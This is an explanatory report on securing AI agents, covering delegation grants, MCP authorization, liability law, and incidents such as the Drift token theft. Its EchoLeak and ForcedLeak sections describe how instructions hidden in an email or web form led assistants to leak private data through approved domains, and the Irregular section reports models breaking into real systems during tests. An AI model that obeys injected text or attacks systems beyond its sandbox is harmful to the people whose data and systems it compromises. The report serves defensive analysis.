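When the support assistant posts a comment, the tracker vendor's server receives a valid token for the firm's account. The vendor can't tell from the token whether an engineer or the assistant made the request, or which customer's message prompted it. Some identity specialists therefore want every request to carry proof of who is asking, on whose behalf, and within what limits.

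The case for requiring proof of identity and authority is strongest when a request crosses from one organisation to another. A firm and its vendor cannot inspect each other's systems, so neither can rely on the other's precautions. Each can still refuse a bad request, but only if the request carries evidence of who sent it and on whose authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for linking every agent to a responsible party that any counterparty can verify. Without that link, investigators may trace an incident to an agent that belongs to none of the organisations involved.

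Many organisations instead give agents a person's own passwords, keys and session cookies, according to the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information*, filed in March 2026, calls this practice the most pressing threat. The Foundation's members described private equity firms whose assistants read merger documents under a partner's login, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then attribute everything to the person, so an investigator can't tell whether the person or the agent acted. The Foundation gives no figures for how common the practice is.

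### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The name dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which described an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

The operating system let Tymshare's compiler write to a system directory because the compiler kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, although the user did not, so it overwrote the records.

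Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the system, with no way to specify which one to use. The code that wrote the output had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable references that Miller later built on. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

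The support assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the firm's authority over the disk and the tracker but works for customers who have almost none. When a customer's log mentions another customer's file, the assistant can open that file because the firm's permissions allow it. Checking the assistant's identity wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant is what it claims to be.

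The firm could instead issue each ticket with a grant that covers only that customer's log, and put a check in front of the file server that refuses any read outside the grant. Naming another customer's file would then not give access to it. The harness, rather than the model, would have to attach the grant, because the model is no better than the compiler at keeping two sources of authority apart.

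### A chain of grants, with numbers

Suppose the firm also lets the assistant settle billing complaints. At 2:00, a support manager gives the assistant, agent A, permission for one hour to read customers' invoices and pay refunds of up to $100. A asks agent B, run by a payments company, to refund one customer. B needs the tax on one invoice, so it asks agent C, run by a tax-software company, to calculate it.

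| Grant | May read | May pay | Expires | May pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to A | All invoices | Up to $100 | 3:00 | Two more times |
| A to B | One customer's invoices | Up to $40 | 2:30 | Once more |
| B to C | One invoice | Nothing | 2:15 | No |

*AIP* (2026), short for Agent Identity Protocol, is a design for chains like this one. The manager signs the first block, which sets the permissions, the spending limit, the expiry time and how many times agents may pass the grant on. A adds a block signed with its own key, which names B, states the purpose and narrows the permissions. B does the same for C. If B tried to let C pay $50, the chain would fail verification, because no block may grant more than the one before it.

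*Bounded Agents* (2026) expresses the narrowing as a formula:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a party in the chain, S is what that party may do, and ⊓ keeps only what both sides allow. If A may refund up to $100, B can refund up to $40 if its role permits $40, but only up to $100 if its role permits $500. In this design, the surrounding software calculates the limits, so injected text can't make an agent raise its own limit.

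Before acting, B checks that the manager and A signed their blocks, that A's block names B, and that the refund is within the limits. C makes the same checks on three blocks, then presents the chain to the firm's invoice system. That system may never have dealt with C. It has to recognise the manager's key, follow the signatures from that key to C, and confirm that C is asking for the one permitted invoice before 2:15. If C asked for a refund, the system would refuse, even though both grants above C's allow payments.

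Suppose the manager withdraws A's grant at 2:10. On every request, the verifier in *AgentCap* (2026) checks whether any grant has been revoked, working from the last back to the first, and never relies on an earlier result. The next requests from B and C therefore fail, even though nobody has contacted either company. If A had withdrawn only B's grant, B and C would have lost access, but A would have kept it. Revoking a grant doesn't reverse a refund that B has already paid. The verifier needs a current list of revoked grants, and if its copy is old, C can keep reading the invoice until the copy updates or until 2:15.

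Narrowing each grant doesn't by itself limit total spending. A could grant $60 to B and $60 to another agent, and each grant would be smaller than A's own $100, but together they would allow $120. According to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), AIP applies its ceiling to each token separately and leaves control of total spending to the software that runs the agents. Some service has to keep a running balance and subtract each payment from it.

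More simply, A could send its own token to B, which would forward it to C. C needs to read only one invoice for a few minutes, but the token would let C read every invoice and pay out $100 until 3:00. The logs would show A as the source of every request, and the manager could stop C only by cutting off all three agents. A thief who broke into any one of the three companies could also get everything the token allows.

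The chain is clearly safer, but it is much less established. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that several proposals share its main features, but calls this a shared intuition among a few early sources rather than a consensus. Researchers also haven't settled how to describe a task precisely enough for software to check while keeping the description understandable to users. For example, a computer can check $40 and 2:30 more easily than the condition that B should pay only if the complaint is justified.

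### The Salesloft Drift thefts

An attack in August 2025 showed how much damage stolen delegated access can do. Salesloft, a sales-software company, ran an AI chat agent called Drift, which its customers connected to their accounts at other companies. Many connected it to Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, describes how an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers' accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems.

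The tokens were genuine, so the attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens. In a notice that day, Salesloft urged customers to reconnect Drift but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), did not mention the token theft. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens and told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

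Google's report calls the affected Salesforce accounts "numerous" and gives no total. The often-repeated figure of more than 700 organisations comes from The Hacker News (2025), which attributes it to Google and describes those organisations as potentially affected.

The report doesn't give the tokens' lifetimes either. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients, places the intruders' access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June. If they took the tokens in that period, the access the tokens gave them still worked more than five weeks later.

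Access tokens that expired within minutes would have stopped a thief who had copied nothing else, but the attackers also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the account holder again. Narrower permissions would have been a more reliable protection, if Drift could have done its job with them. The attackers queried customers' support cases, and it is hard to see why a website's chat agent would need to export those in bulk.

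### What MCP's rules cover

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, covers one step of a chain like the one above. When the support firm's harness first calls the tracker server without a token, the server refuses and points it to an authorization server, which issues tokens. An engineer at the firm approves the request in a browser. The harness has to name the tracker server when it requests the token, so that the tracker server can recognise tokens meant for a different server.

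The July revision also requires the harness to check the issuer's name whenever the authorization server's reply includes it. Without this check, an attacker who controls one authorization server can trick a client into sending the attacker a login code issued by an honest server. Authorization servers don't yet have to include their names, but the project expects to require this in a later revision.

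Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) rules out the shared token by requiring the tracker server to obtain a separate token for any other service it calls. It also covers a version of Hardy's problem in proxies, which are servers that connect clients to someone else's service. A proxy may use the same ID with that service for all its clients. Once a user has approved the ID, the service may remember the approval and skip the consent page. An attacker could then register a new client with the proxy and obtain access the user never approved. The proxy must therefore ask the user to approve each newly registered client.

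These rules leave the rest of the chain to others. The service behind the tracker server receives that server's own token, and may get no information about the firm, the assistant or the customer. In March, the OpenID Foundation complained that MCP doesn't pass on these identities. The July revision doesn't appear to have changed that. Tabata describes the revision's six changes to authorization as clarifications of established practice, and none adds a record of who delegated what.

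Authorization is also optional in MCP, and local servers that use stdio aren't supposed to follow these rules. They take their credentials from their environment instead. The project recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them. Permissions also tend to grow during a long job, because a client that needs a new one requests it together with all those it had before. This keeps the agent from losing access halfway through a task, but a delegation chain depends on permissions narrowing, not growing.

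### Deciding whose signatures to trust

The OpenID Foundation's main recommendation is to give each agent its own credentials, verifiably linked to both its software and the person or organisation it acts for. An employer could then disable one agent without locking out the employee it acts for. The Foundation wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes, but reports that its members have seen tokens in production that last four months. The support firm couldn't fully follow this advice because, as of March, most AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required customers to use API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, for direct access to their models.

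A signature helps a receiver only if the receiver knows which keys to trust. The tracker vendor might receive requests from the agents of thousands of companies, and it can't contact each company to confirm its key. The Foundation proposes a "trust fabric", in which a few recognised authorities vouch for the organisations that issue identities and publish signed limits on what each may issue. A receiver that meets an unfamiliar agent follows the signatures up to an authority it already trusts, and refuses the request if it can't find one. The Foundation offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one way to build this.

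This view has precedents in Windows code signing, Secure Boot, which checks software as a computer starts, and the certificates in cable modems. Each covers hundreds of millions of devices or more, so signatures and revocation can evidently work at that scale. But Microsoft governs what Windows accepts, and cable operators decide which modems may join their networks. No equivalent authority exists yet for agents, and creating one would give whoever ran it a great deal of power.

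The Foundation acknowledges problems that current standards don't solve. For example, OAuth assumes that one person grants access to one application. If an agent serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions, it is unclear whether the agent should have only the permissions they all share or every permission any of them has.

### Signed messages between agents

A secure connection protects a message only as far as the next agent. If agent A's instructions reach agent C through agent B, C needs to know that B didn't alter them. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reports that messages in Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, have no field for verifying their integrity, so the protocol doesn't give C a way to check.

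In *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) propose the October design, from the telecoms company Orange. Each agent receives credentials for one task only, and both ends of every connection prove their identity. Each message travels in a signed envelope, in a format that always encodes the same content as the same bytes. With an ordinary text format, an intermediary can change the spacing or order without changing the meaning, and the signature then fails. The sender can also attach a zero-knowledge proof to show that the message follows the task's policy without revealing its contents.

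This design has been specified but not built, so there is no evidence yet of how well it resists attacks. Its designers expect the proofs to be slow to generate and the envelopes to grow as each agent adds its own proof. They plan to record revocations on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties share, so a revoked agent might still connect for a short period. They acknowledge that a malicious or mistaken result will pass if it fits the policy.

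*PCM* (2026), or Proof-Carrying Messages, addresses part of that weakness. In its example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. A signature proves which agent sent the request, but not that its claims are true. PCM therefore attaches records from a log that the sending agent can't write to, so the receiver can check whether the events described in the message happened. The hard part is getting different systems to agree on exactly what a record proves.

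*Signed but Not Safe* tested ways for agents to pass on a user's requirements and found some evidence that checking matters more than format. Putting the requirements in a structured form did little by itself, and the safety gain in ordinary conditions came from checking actions against them. The paper's case for signatures depends on a separate test in which someone alters messages in transit. It also recommends that deployers take the requirements only from the authenticated user, or have the user confirm them before anyone signs. Otherwise, an instruction from a customer's log could end up in the signed list, and every later agent would treat it as genuine.

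### Harmful requests with valid credentials

The support assistant could have had its own identity, a short-lived token and a properly signed grant, and still have published another customer's data after reading an instruction to do so in a log. If the grant allowed it to read the disk and post comments, the tracker vendor would have verified every signature and published the file. The vendor could have refused only if the grant limited comments to the current customer's data and the vendor could tell whose data it had received. The OpenID Foundation acknowledges that its trust fabric does not address prompt injection.

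Proof of identity would still help the firm after a leak. The vendor's log would record that the assistant had posted the file while working on a particular ticket, and the firm could revoke the assistant's access without revoking its engineers'. In the Drift case, companies with a similar record might have known sooner which exports to investigate. Proof of identity therefore limits how long an attack can continue and makes it easier to trace, but the permissions granted matter more for preventing the first leak.

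### Identity standards as a barrier to entry

Wallsten and Lam call agent identity the clearest example of a security standard that could keep competitors out. Many of the companies that replied to NIST want verifiable identities for agents, and several promote their own designs. GoDaddy, which sells web domains, proposes a naming service for agents that relies on domains. If NIST chose one design, everyone else would have to build for it, and its owner would gain a lasting advantage. A voluntary standard might have much the same effect, because courts could use it to judge negligence, and government buyers and insurers could require it. Wallsten and Lam don't consider industry capture a major problem now, because the companies involved work on many different parts of an agent and none dominates.

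The volunteer who wrote the file server would probably notice the effects of identity requirements before a large company did. Anyone can create a signing key for free, but a signature from an unknown key shows only that the same key signed earlier versions. If big customers accept identities only from a few approved issuers, the volunteer must satisfy one of those issuers or lose those customers. The OpenID Foundation replies that small teams and even households could run a minimal version of its trust fabric. That answers the worry about cost, but the tracker vendor still wouldn't have to trust an authority run by a household.

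A standard could reduce this risk by specifying what a receiver must check and leaving the choice of issuer open. MCP does roughly this for its single step. It builds on OAuth, which many companies already use, and lets each server's operator choose an authorization server. Delegation chains are further from a common format. *InterSAGE* (2026) criticises AIP for requiring everyone who verifies a chain to run a special rule engine, and proposes a simpler comparison of permissions instead. A tracker vendor that wanted to accept both would have to support two systems. The support firm could avoid waiting for a common format by buying an integrated product, whose vendor can issue and check the credentials for its own components.

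## The view that one vendor should answer for the whole agent

With an integrated product, the support firm would also know whom to call after a leak. One company would have built the harness, the model and the connections to the tracker and the files, so it would have no other maintainer to blame.

The companies that sell such products make this argument most directly. Salesforce, for example, sells Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with a business's customer records. According to MarTech's *Salesforce announces initiatives to bring trust and governance to AI agents*, the company presents its products as a fully integrated foundation for secure AI, unlike the "fragmented point solutions" available elsewhere. It promises control and visibility at every stage of deployment because Agentforce runs on the same platform as the data. For the support firm, this could mean a single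 log showing the customer's message, the model's request and the file the agent opened. In the assembled version, the laboratory, the tracker vendor and the firm would each hold part of that record.

Anthropic, which builds both models and products, told NIST that it therefore faces security problems "across the full stack". It trains the model to resist prompt injection, runs classifiers (programs that flag suspicious text or activity) on the model's input, output and internal workings, and adds permission prompts in the product. Many safeguards start in the harness or product, and Anthropic then uses training to reinforce the ones that work. The support firm can't do this with a rented model. Anthropic also released its browsing agent, Claude in Chrome, to about a thousand subscribers first, and used what it learned to build safeguards before offering the agent to all paying users. The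 volunteer who wrote the file server can't limit who installs it in this way.

A vendor that runs the product can also repair it for everyone at once. After fixing a serious flaw in Copilot in 2025, Microsoft announced that "no customer action is required". By comparison, when an MCP library is fixed, each harness's maintainers have to adopt the fix, and then each deployer has to do the same.

The remaining argument is about money. sarahbmyers, a critic of this view, recalls in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI* that security needs scarce engineers and expensive infrastructure, which companies like Google and Apple could afford. Many security specialists thought the results good enough. The essay objects that these companies protected what they needed to sell their products, such as online payments, but had little reason to protect people from the companies' own data collection.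 It also objects to companies "grading their own homework", a problem that grows when one company owns every layer.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a user's email and files to answer questions about them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending the user a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

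*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how several of Microsoft's safeguards failed in turn. A classifier that looked for injected instructions missed the ones in the email because they read like an ordinary request to a colleague. When the user later asked a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the email's instructions to put private details into the web address of an image. A filter for outside links overlooked one way of writing them. The user's application then tried to load the image automatically. Microsoft had limited image loading to approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

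The Teams service and the list of approved domains both worked as Microsoft had designed them. Microsoft owned both and could have tested them together with Copilot, but outsiders found the combination first. They took about three months to reverse engineer Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

The repair took four to five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but more problems emerged in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Goldman gives the total as five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called "on the (very) high side". Gruss said part of the delay came from finding the right teams inside Microsoft and teaching them about a new kind of flaw. A single vendor can evidently have some of the same trouble as separate maintainers, although it can order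 its teams to cooperate.

Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said none were affected. Aim waited for the full fix before publishing its findings on 11 June. The delay was reasonable, because earlier publication would also have told attackers about the flaw, but it gave customers little chance to protect themselves and left them dependent on how quickly Microsoft fixed it.

### ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce

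Gruss warned in June that Agentforce might have a similar weakness. On 28 July, another security company, Noma Security, reported one to Salesforce.

The flaw, ForcedLeak, involved the web forms that businesses use to collect enquiries from potential customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes how an attacker could write instructions in a form, which Salesforce would store as customer data. If an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent would carry out the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's. Salesforce allowed data to go only to approved domains, but the registration of one had expired, so an attacker could buy it cheaply and collect the data there.

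The head of Aim's research group described ForcedLeak to The Hacker News (2025) as a variant of EchoLeak. In both cases, the vendor let strangers' text reach an agent that could read private data, and relied on a list of approved domains that attackers could exploit.

Salesforce acknowledged the report after three days and had a fix in place on 8 September, six weeks after the report, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. The company secured the expired domain and began blocking agents from sending output to addresses the customer had not approved.

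This repair did require work from customers. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to list every outside domain their agents legitimately used, or Salesforce would block the agents' links to it. Any domain they added became trusted throughout their Salesforce system, so approving too many in a hurry could create new openings for attackers. Infosecurity Magazine also advised customers to search their stored enquiries for suspicious instructions.

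| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instructions came from | An email | A public web form |
| How data could leave | Through a Microsoft service on the approved list | To an expired domain on the approved list |
| Time from report to fix | Four to five months | Six weeks |
| What customers had to do | Nothing | Approve the domains their agents needed; check stored enquiries |

Salesforce could not have written the lists of trusted addresses itself, because only the customers knew which outside sites their agents needed. An integrated vendor can take over most of the technical work, but it still needs the deployer's knowledge of what the agent is for.

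### The Irregular test incidents

AI laboratories that sell their own agents come closest to owning every layer, but they also rely on outside suppliers. In the summer of 2026, four of these laboratories turned out to share a supplier whose mistake had let their models attack real organisations.

The supplier was Irregular, a startup that tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that it has roughly 45 employees. Irregular typically tells a model to break into a target inside an environment that is often cut off from the internet. In one scenario, the environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and models broke into real systems.

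Anthropic disclosed its cases first, on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) recounts that it had begun checking its records after OpenAI reported a separate break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found that Claude models had compromised a total of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. In a report quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic attributed the error to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

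OpenAI's account, which Willison also quotes, described a misconfigured environment in a test that Irregular ran. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, so the model attacked a real website. On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, according to Reuters (2026). One person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model had changed another company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google disclosed its case last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four laboratories in late July. Anthropic says it notified Irregular on 27 July. Both accounts may be true if Irregular then checked its work for other clients.

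Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted that the company had made an error, but said the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traced every disclosure to one scenario, which it had fixed before 30 July, and argued that these were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that a shared cause does not make several break-ins a single incident. Irregular had also been slow to describe the extent of the problem. On 7 August, it declined to say whether the error had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

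These incidents weaken the claim that a vendor who owns the agent has nobody else to blame. Meta named Irregular in its first public explanation, while Anthropic accepted part of the fault. The incidents happened in tests, so they don't show that integrated products are less secure for customers, but products can have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* mentions an attack on Amazon's coding assistant, in which someone hijacked an extension by proposing a malicious change to its code on GitHub.

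The incidents are also some evidence for the integrated view, because one owner with complete records can investigate quickly once it decides to look. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, while the two affected organisations it had reached had not detected anything.

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected the explanation in a letter to Meta, calling "misconfigurations" with testing partners unacceptable when the stakes were so high. A customer could reasonably apply the same standard to an integrated product. The vendor, not the customer, chose the suppliers, so a promise to answer for the whole agent means little unless it covers the suppliers' mistakes.

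### The case for open components

Although Anthropic has integrated products of its own, it argues against letting one company control the connections. When protocols are open, it says, AI companies have to compete on the quality of their models and the safety of their products because they can't win customers by controlling an integration that others need. If the support firm came to distrust its laboratory, it could switch to another laboratory's model and keep its tracker server. Anthropic warned NIST that allowing "a small number of gatekeepers" to control the tool ecosystem would weaken this competition.

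Anthropic would gain from that outcome. Every new MCP server makes Claude more useful, usually at no cost to Anthropic, and open connections let it compete with rivals that own popular office software. It keeps its own models closed and decides which connectors to list in its directory. Its argument is mainly about competition, and competition improves security only if customers can tell which products are safer. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to measure this.

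The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) makes a more direct security argument, that closed systems can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect and insiders may not be able to fix alone. If more people can examine a system, more of them can find and repair its flaws. The Foundation wants companies to publish harnesses as well as model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. It concedes that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. The Foundation hosts many open-source projects, including MCP, so it has an interest in companies choosing open software.

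In July 2026 the Linux Foundation joined NVIDIA and other companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which plans to build and share open security tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that open source allows a defence with "no single point of failure". Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where closed AI tools blocked the company's attempt to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open model on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions. This is good evidence for having a second model available in an emergency, but it concerns the tools used to investigate an attack, not how the agent that needs protection is built.

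NVIDIA sells the processors that both open and closed models run on, and it would probably sell more if many organisations ran their own models. The Alliance's members also include Microsoft and Salesforce, which sell the two integrated products above. Their membership doesn't contradict selling those products, because the Alliance says the world needs both open and closed models.

The argument from inspection also supports open code more than it supports assembling an agent from independent parts. A single vendor could publish its harness and still build, run and update the whole product, but the support firm's assembled agent includes a remote tracker server whose code the firm cannot read. The firm's benefit from inspection depends on which components are open and whether anyone examines them. The launch code in MCP's official libraries was public, yet many products built on it had the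 same weakness. A reader also can't predict from open code exactly what a model will do, as sarahbmyers acknowledges while still considering such code much better than a "closed black box".

Critics of integration worry most about a flaw that reaches every customer at once. That danger grows with the number of organisations that share a component, whoever owns it. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, so an attacker who knew about EchoLeak would have had many targets. A popular open library creates the same danger, and so did a single testing company with four large clients. Open components help mainly after someone discovers the flaw, because a deployer with capable engineers can repair or replace one without waiting for its maintainer.

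### How to compare the two

A fair comparison would match integrated and assembled agents that do the same job with the same access to data. Researchers would spend equal effort attacking each group and count the serious flaws they find. Public flaw reports are a poor substitute because they partly reflect how hard people looked, and a vendor that fixes a flaw on its own servers may never disclose it.

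Repair times need similar care, because a fix protects a deployer of an assembled agent only after someone installs it. Suppose an integrated product has 1,000 customers and its vendor takes 120 days to repair a flaw. The customers are exposed for 120,000 customer-days. Suppose another 1,000 firms use an open harness whose maintainers publish a fix after 30 days. If 500 firms install it that day, 300 install it on day 120 and 200 still haven't installed it after a year, the total is 15,000 + 36,000 + 73,000, or 124,000 customer-days. The open project published its fix in a quarter of the time, but its users were exposed for slightly longer overall. If the last 200 firms had updated on day 180, the total would have been 87,000, well below the integrated product's.

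Noma's figures don't show whether assembled agents are less secure than integrated ones. Help Net Security reports that Noma checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight kinds of risky capability. Half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted content and had access to sensitive data, the combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. But a risky capability is not necessarily a flaw, and Noma did not examine integrated products in the same way. Noma also sells security software, so it benefits when companies worry about their agents. The published accounts of EchoLeak and ForcedLeak don't compare the two kinds of agent either.

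If the support firm has nobody to install updates, an integrated product would probably be safer, even if its vendor is fairly slow to release fixes. A firm whose engineers install fixes within days would gain less from one.

Buying from one vendor also doesn't guarantee compensation after a leak. EchoLeak caused no known theft, but if an attacker had used it to steal a customer's files, whether Microsoft had to pay would have depended on the contract and the law.

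## The view that the law should assign the cost of failure

When the support assistant publishes a customer's data, the loss may fall on the customer, the firm, or a company that supplied one of the components. The law can shift the loss among them, and supporters of this view want it to fall on whoever could have prevented the leak at the lowest cost.

The argument comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A company that can leave the loss from an accident with its customers has much less reason to spend money on prevention. Calabresi therefore proposed that the party able to prevent the accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", should have to pay for it.

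Legislators don't need to know how to secure an agent to apply this rule. If the right party has to pay for a failure, it has a reason to look for the cheapest remedy, including one that no expert has thought of yet. Safe defaults, vetting and confinement all require somebody to do extra work, often for other people's benefit, and liability would give them a reason to do it.

### A shared flaw, with numbers

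Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same library, and a flaw in it costs each of them an expected $2,000 a year. Each deployer can prevent its own loss for $500 a year, or the library's maintainer can prevent all of the losses for $50,000 a year.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 600 of the deployers | $300,000 | $800,000 | $1,100,000 |
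| All 1,000 deployers | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| The maintainer | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

If the deployers bear the loss, each one that knows about the flaw will spend $500 to avoid losing $2,000, and together they will spend ten times what the repair would have cost the maintainer. They could instead pay the maintainer $50 each, but a deployer who pays nothing also gets the repair, so many will wait for others to pay. A maintainer who has to cover the losses will spend $50,000 to repair the library rather than lose $2,000,000. With fewer than 100 deployers, however, their own precautions would cost less in total than the maintainer's repair.

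Suppose the library lets an agent read every file its account can open, and prevention means closing off the private ones. Only the deployer knows which files are private. If the maintainer had to study each deployer's files to find out, at $3,000 per deployer, prevention would cost $3,000,000. A liable maintainer would rather pay the $2,000,000 in losses, and the leaks would continue. The deployers can still stop the leaks for $500,000, so they should bear the loss. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test along these lines in 1972, asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of prevention and act on the answer.

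Many real flaws probably need work from both the maintainer and the deployers. If the maintainer added a setting for private folders at a cost of $50,000, each of 1,000 deployers might be able to fill it in for $100, and the total would be $150,000. Deployers who bear the whole loss have trouble getting the maintainer to build the setting, for the same reason that they have trouble sharing the cost of a repair. A maintainer who bears the whole loss can build the setting but can't make deployers use it. The law would have to give duties to both, and the European Union has partly done this.

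### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of software makers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts most of its duties on manufacturers, meaning anyone who markets software or hardware under their own name in the course of business, even free of charge. Manufacturers must assess security risks, ship products with secure default settings, list the main software components, and handle flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. They can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

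A manufacturer also has to exercise due diligence when it builds other people's components into its product, including open-source components that nobody sells. Depending on the risk, it might check that a component gets regular security updates, look it up in public databases of known flaws, or run extra tests. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must report the flaw to the component's maintainer, share any fix it has written, and deal with the flaw in its own product.

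This last duty could lead to a result close to the cheapest one in the example. If one of the 1,000 deployers sells a product built on the library and repairs the flaw there, it has to send the repair to the maintainer, who can release it to the other 999. However, the Act doesn't require an unpaid maintainer to accept the repair, and a company that uses the library only in-house has no duty to report the flaw.

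Organisations that support open-source software without selling it, such as some foundations, have lighter duties as "open-source software stewards". A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities on request. It must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in developing the software. The authorities can't fine a steward for any breach of the Act. The foundation that looks after MCP would probably be a steward. In that case, the rule on secure defaults would bind companies that sell products built on MCP's libraries, but not the foundation, regardless of whether the way those libraries start local servers is secure.

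Only manufacturers' reporting duties have begun. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had 24 hours to give the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send fuller details. The duties cover products already on the market as well as new ones. Manufacturers' other duties, and those of stewards, start on 11 December 2027.

Remote components often fall outside the Act. A hosted service counts as part of a product only if the product's manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product would lose a function without it. Standalone cloud services come under a separate EU directive on network security, which generally covers medium-sized and larger providers.

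### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act is mainly about prevention, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation. The Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), they do have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The Directive treats software as a product however a company supplies it, including as an online service, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells someone else's product under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains.

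The maker of a component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* limits this to components that caused the defect and that became part of the product, or connected to it, under the product manufacturer's control. According to Heise's *Software providers beware*, the component's maker can be liable even without a contract with the injured person.

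A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after it supplied the product. Under the new Directive, that defence fails if the defect came from software within the manufacturer's control, including its updates, or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that a product should count as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. The tracker vendor can change its server at any time, so it would find it hard to argue that a defect arose after its control ended. It also couldn't reduce its liability by pointing to the hacker who exploited the defect.

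Proving a defect in an agent could be difficult, because the laboratory, the vendor and the firm each hold part of the record. The Directive helps by letting a court order a defendant to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible, and presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses.

Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product may still be liable, so an injured person usually has someone to sue. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as a commercial activity, even if the software costs nothing.

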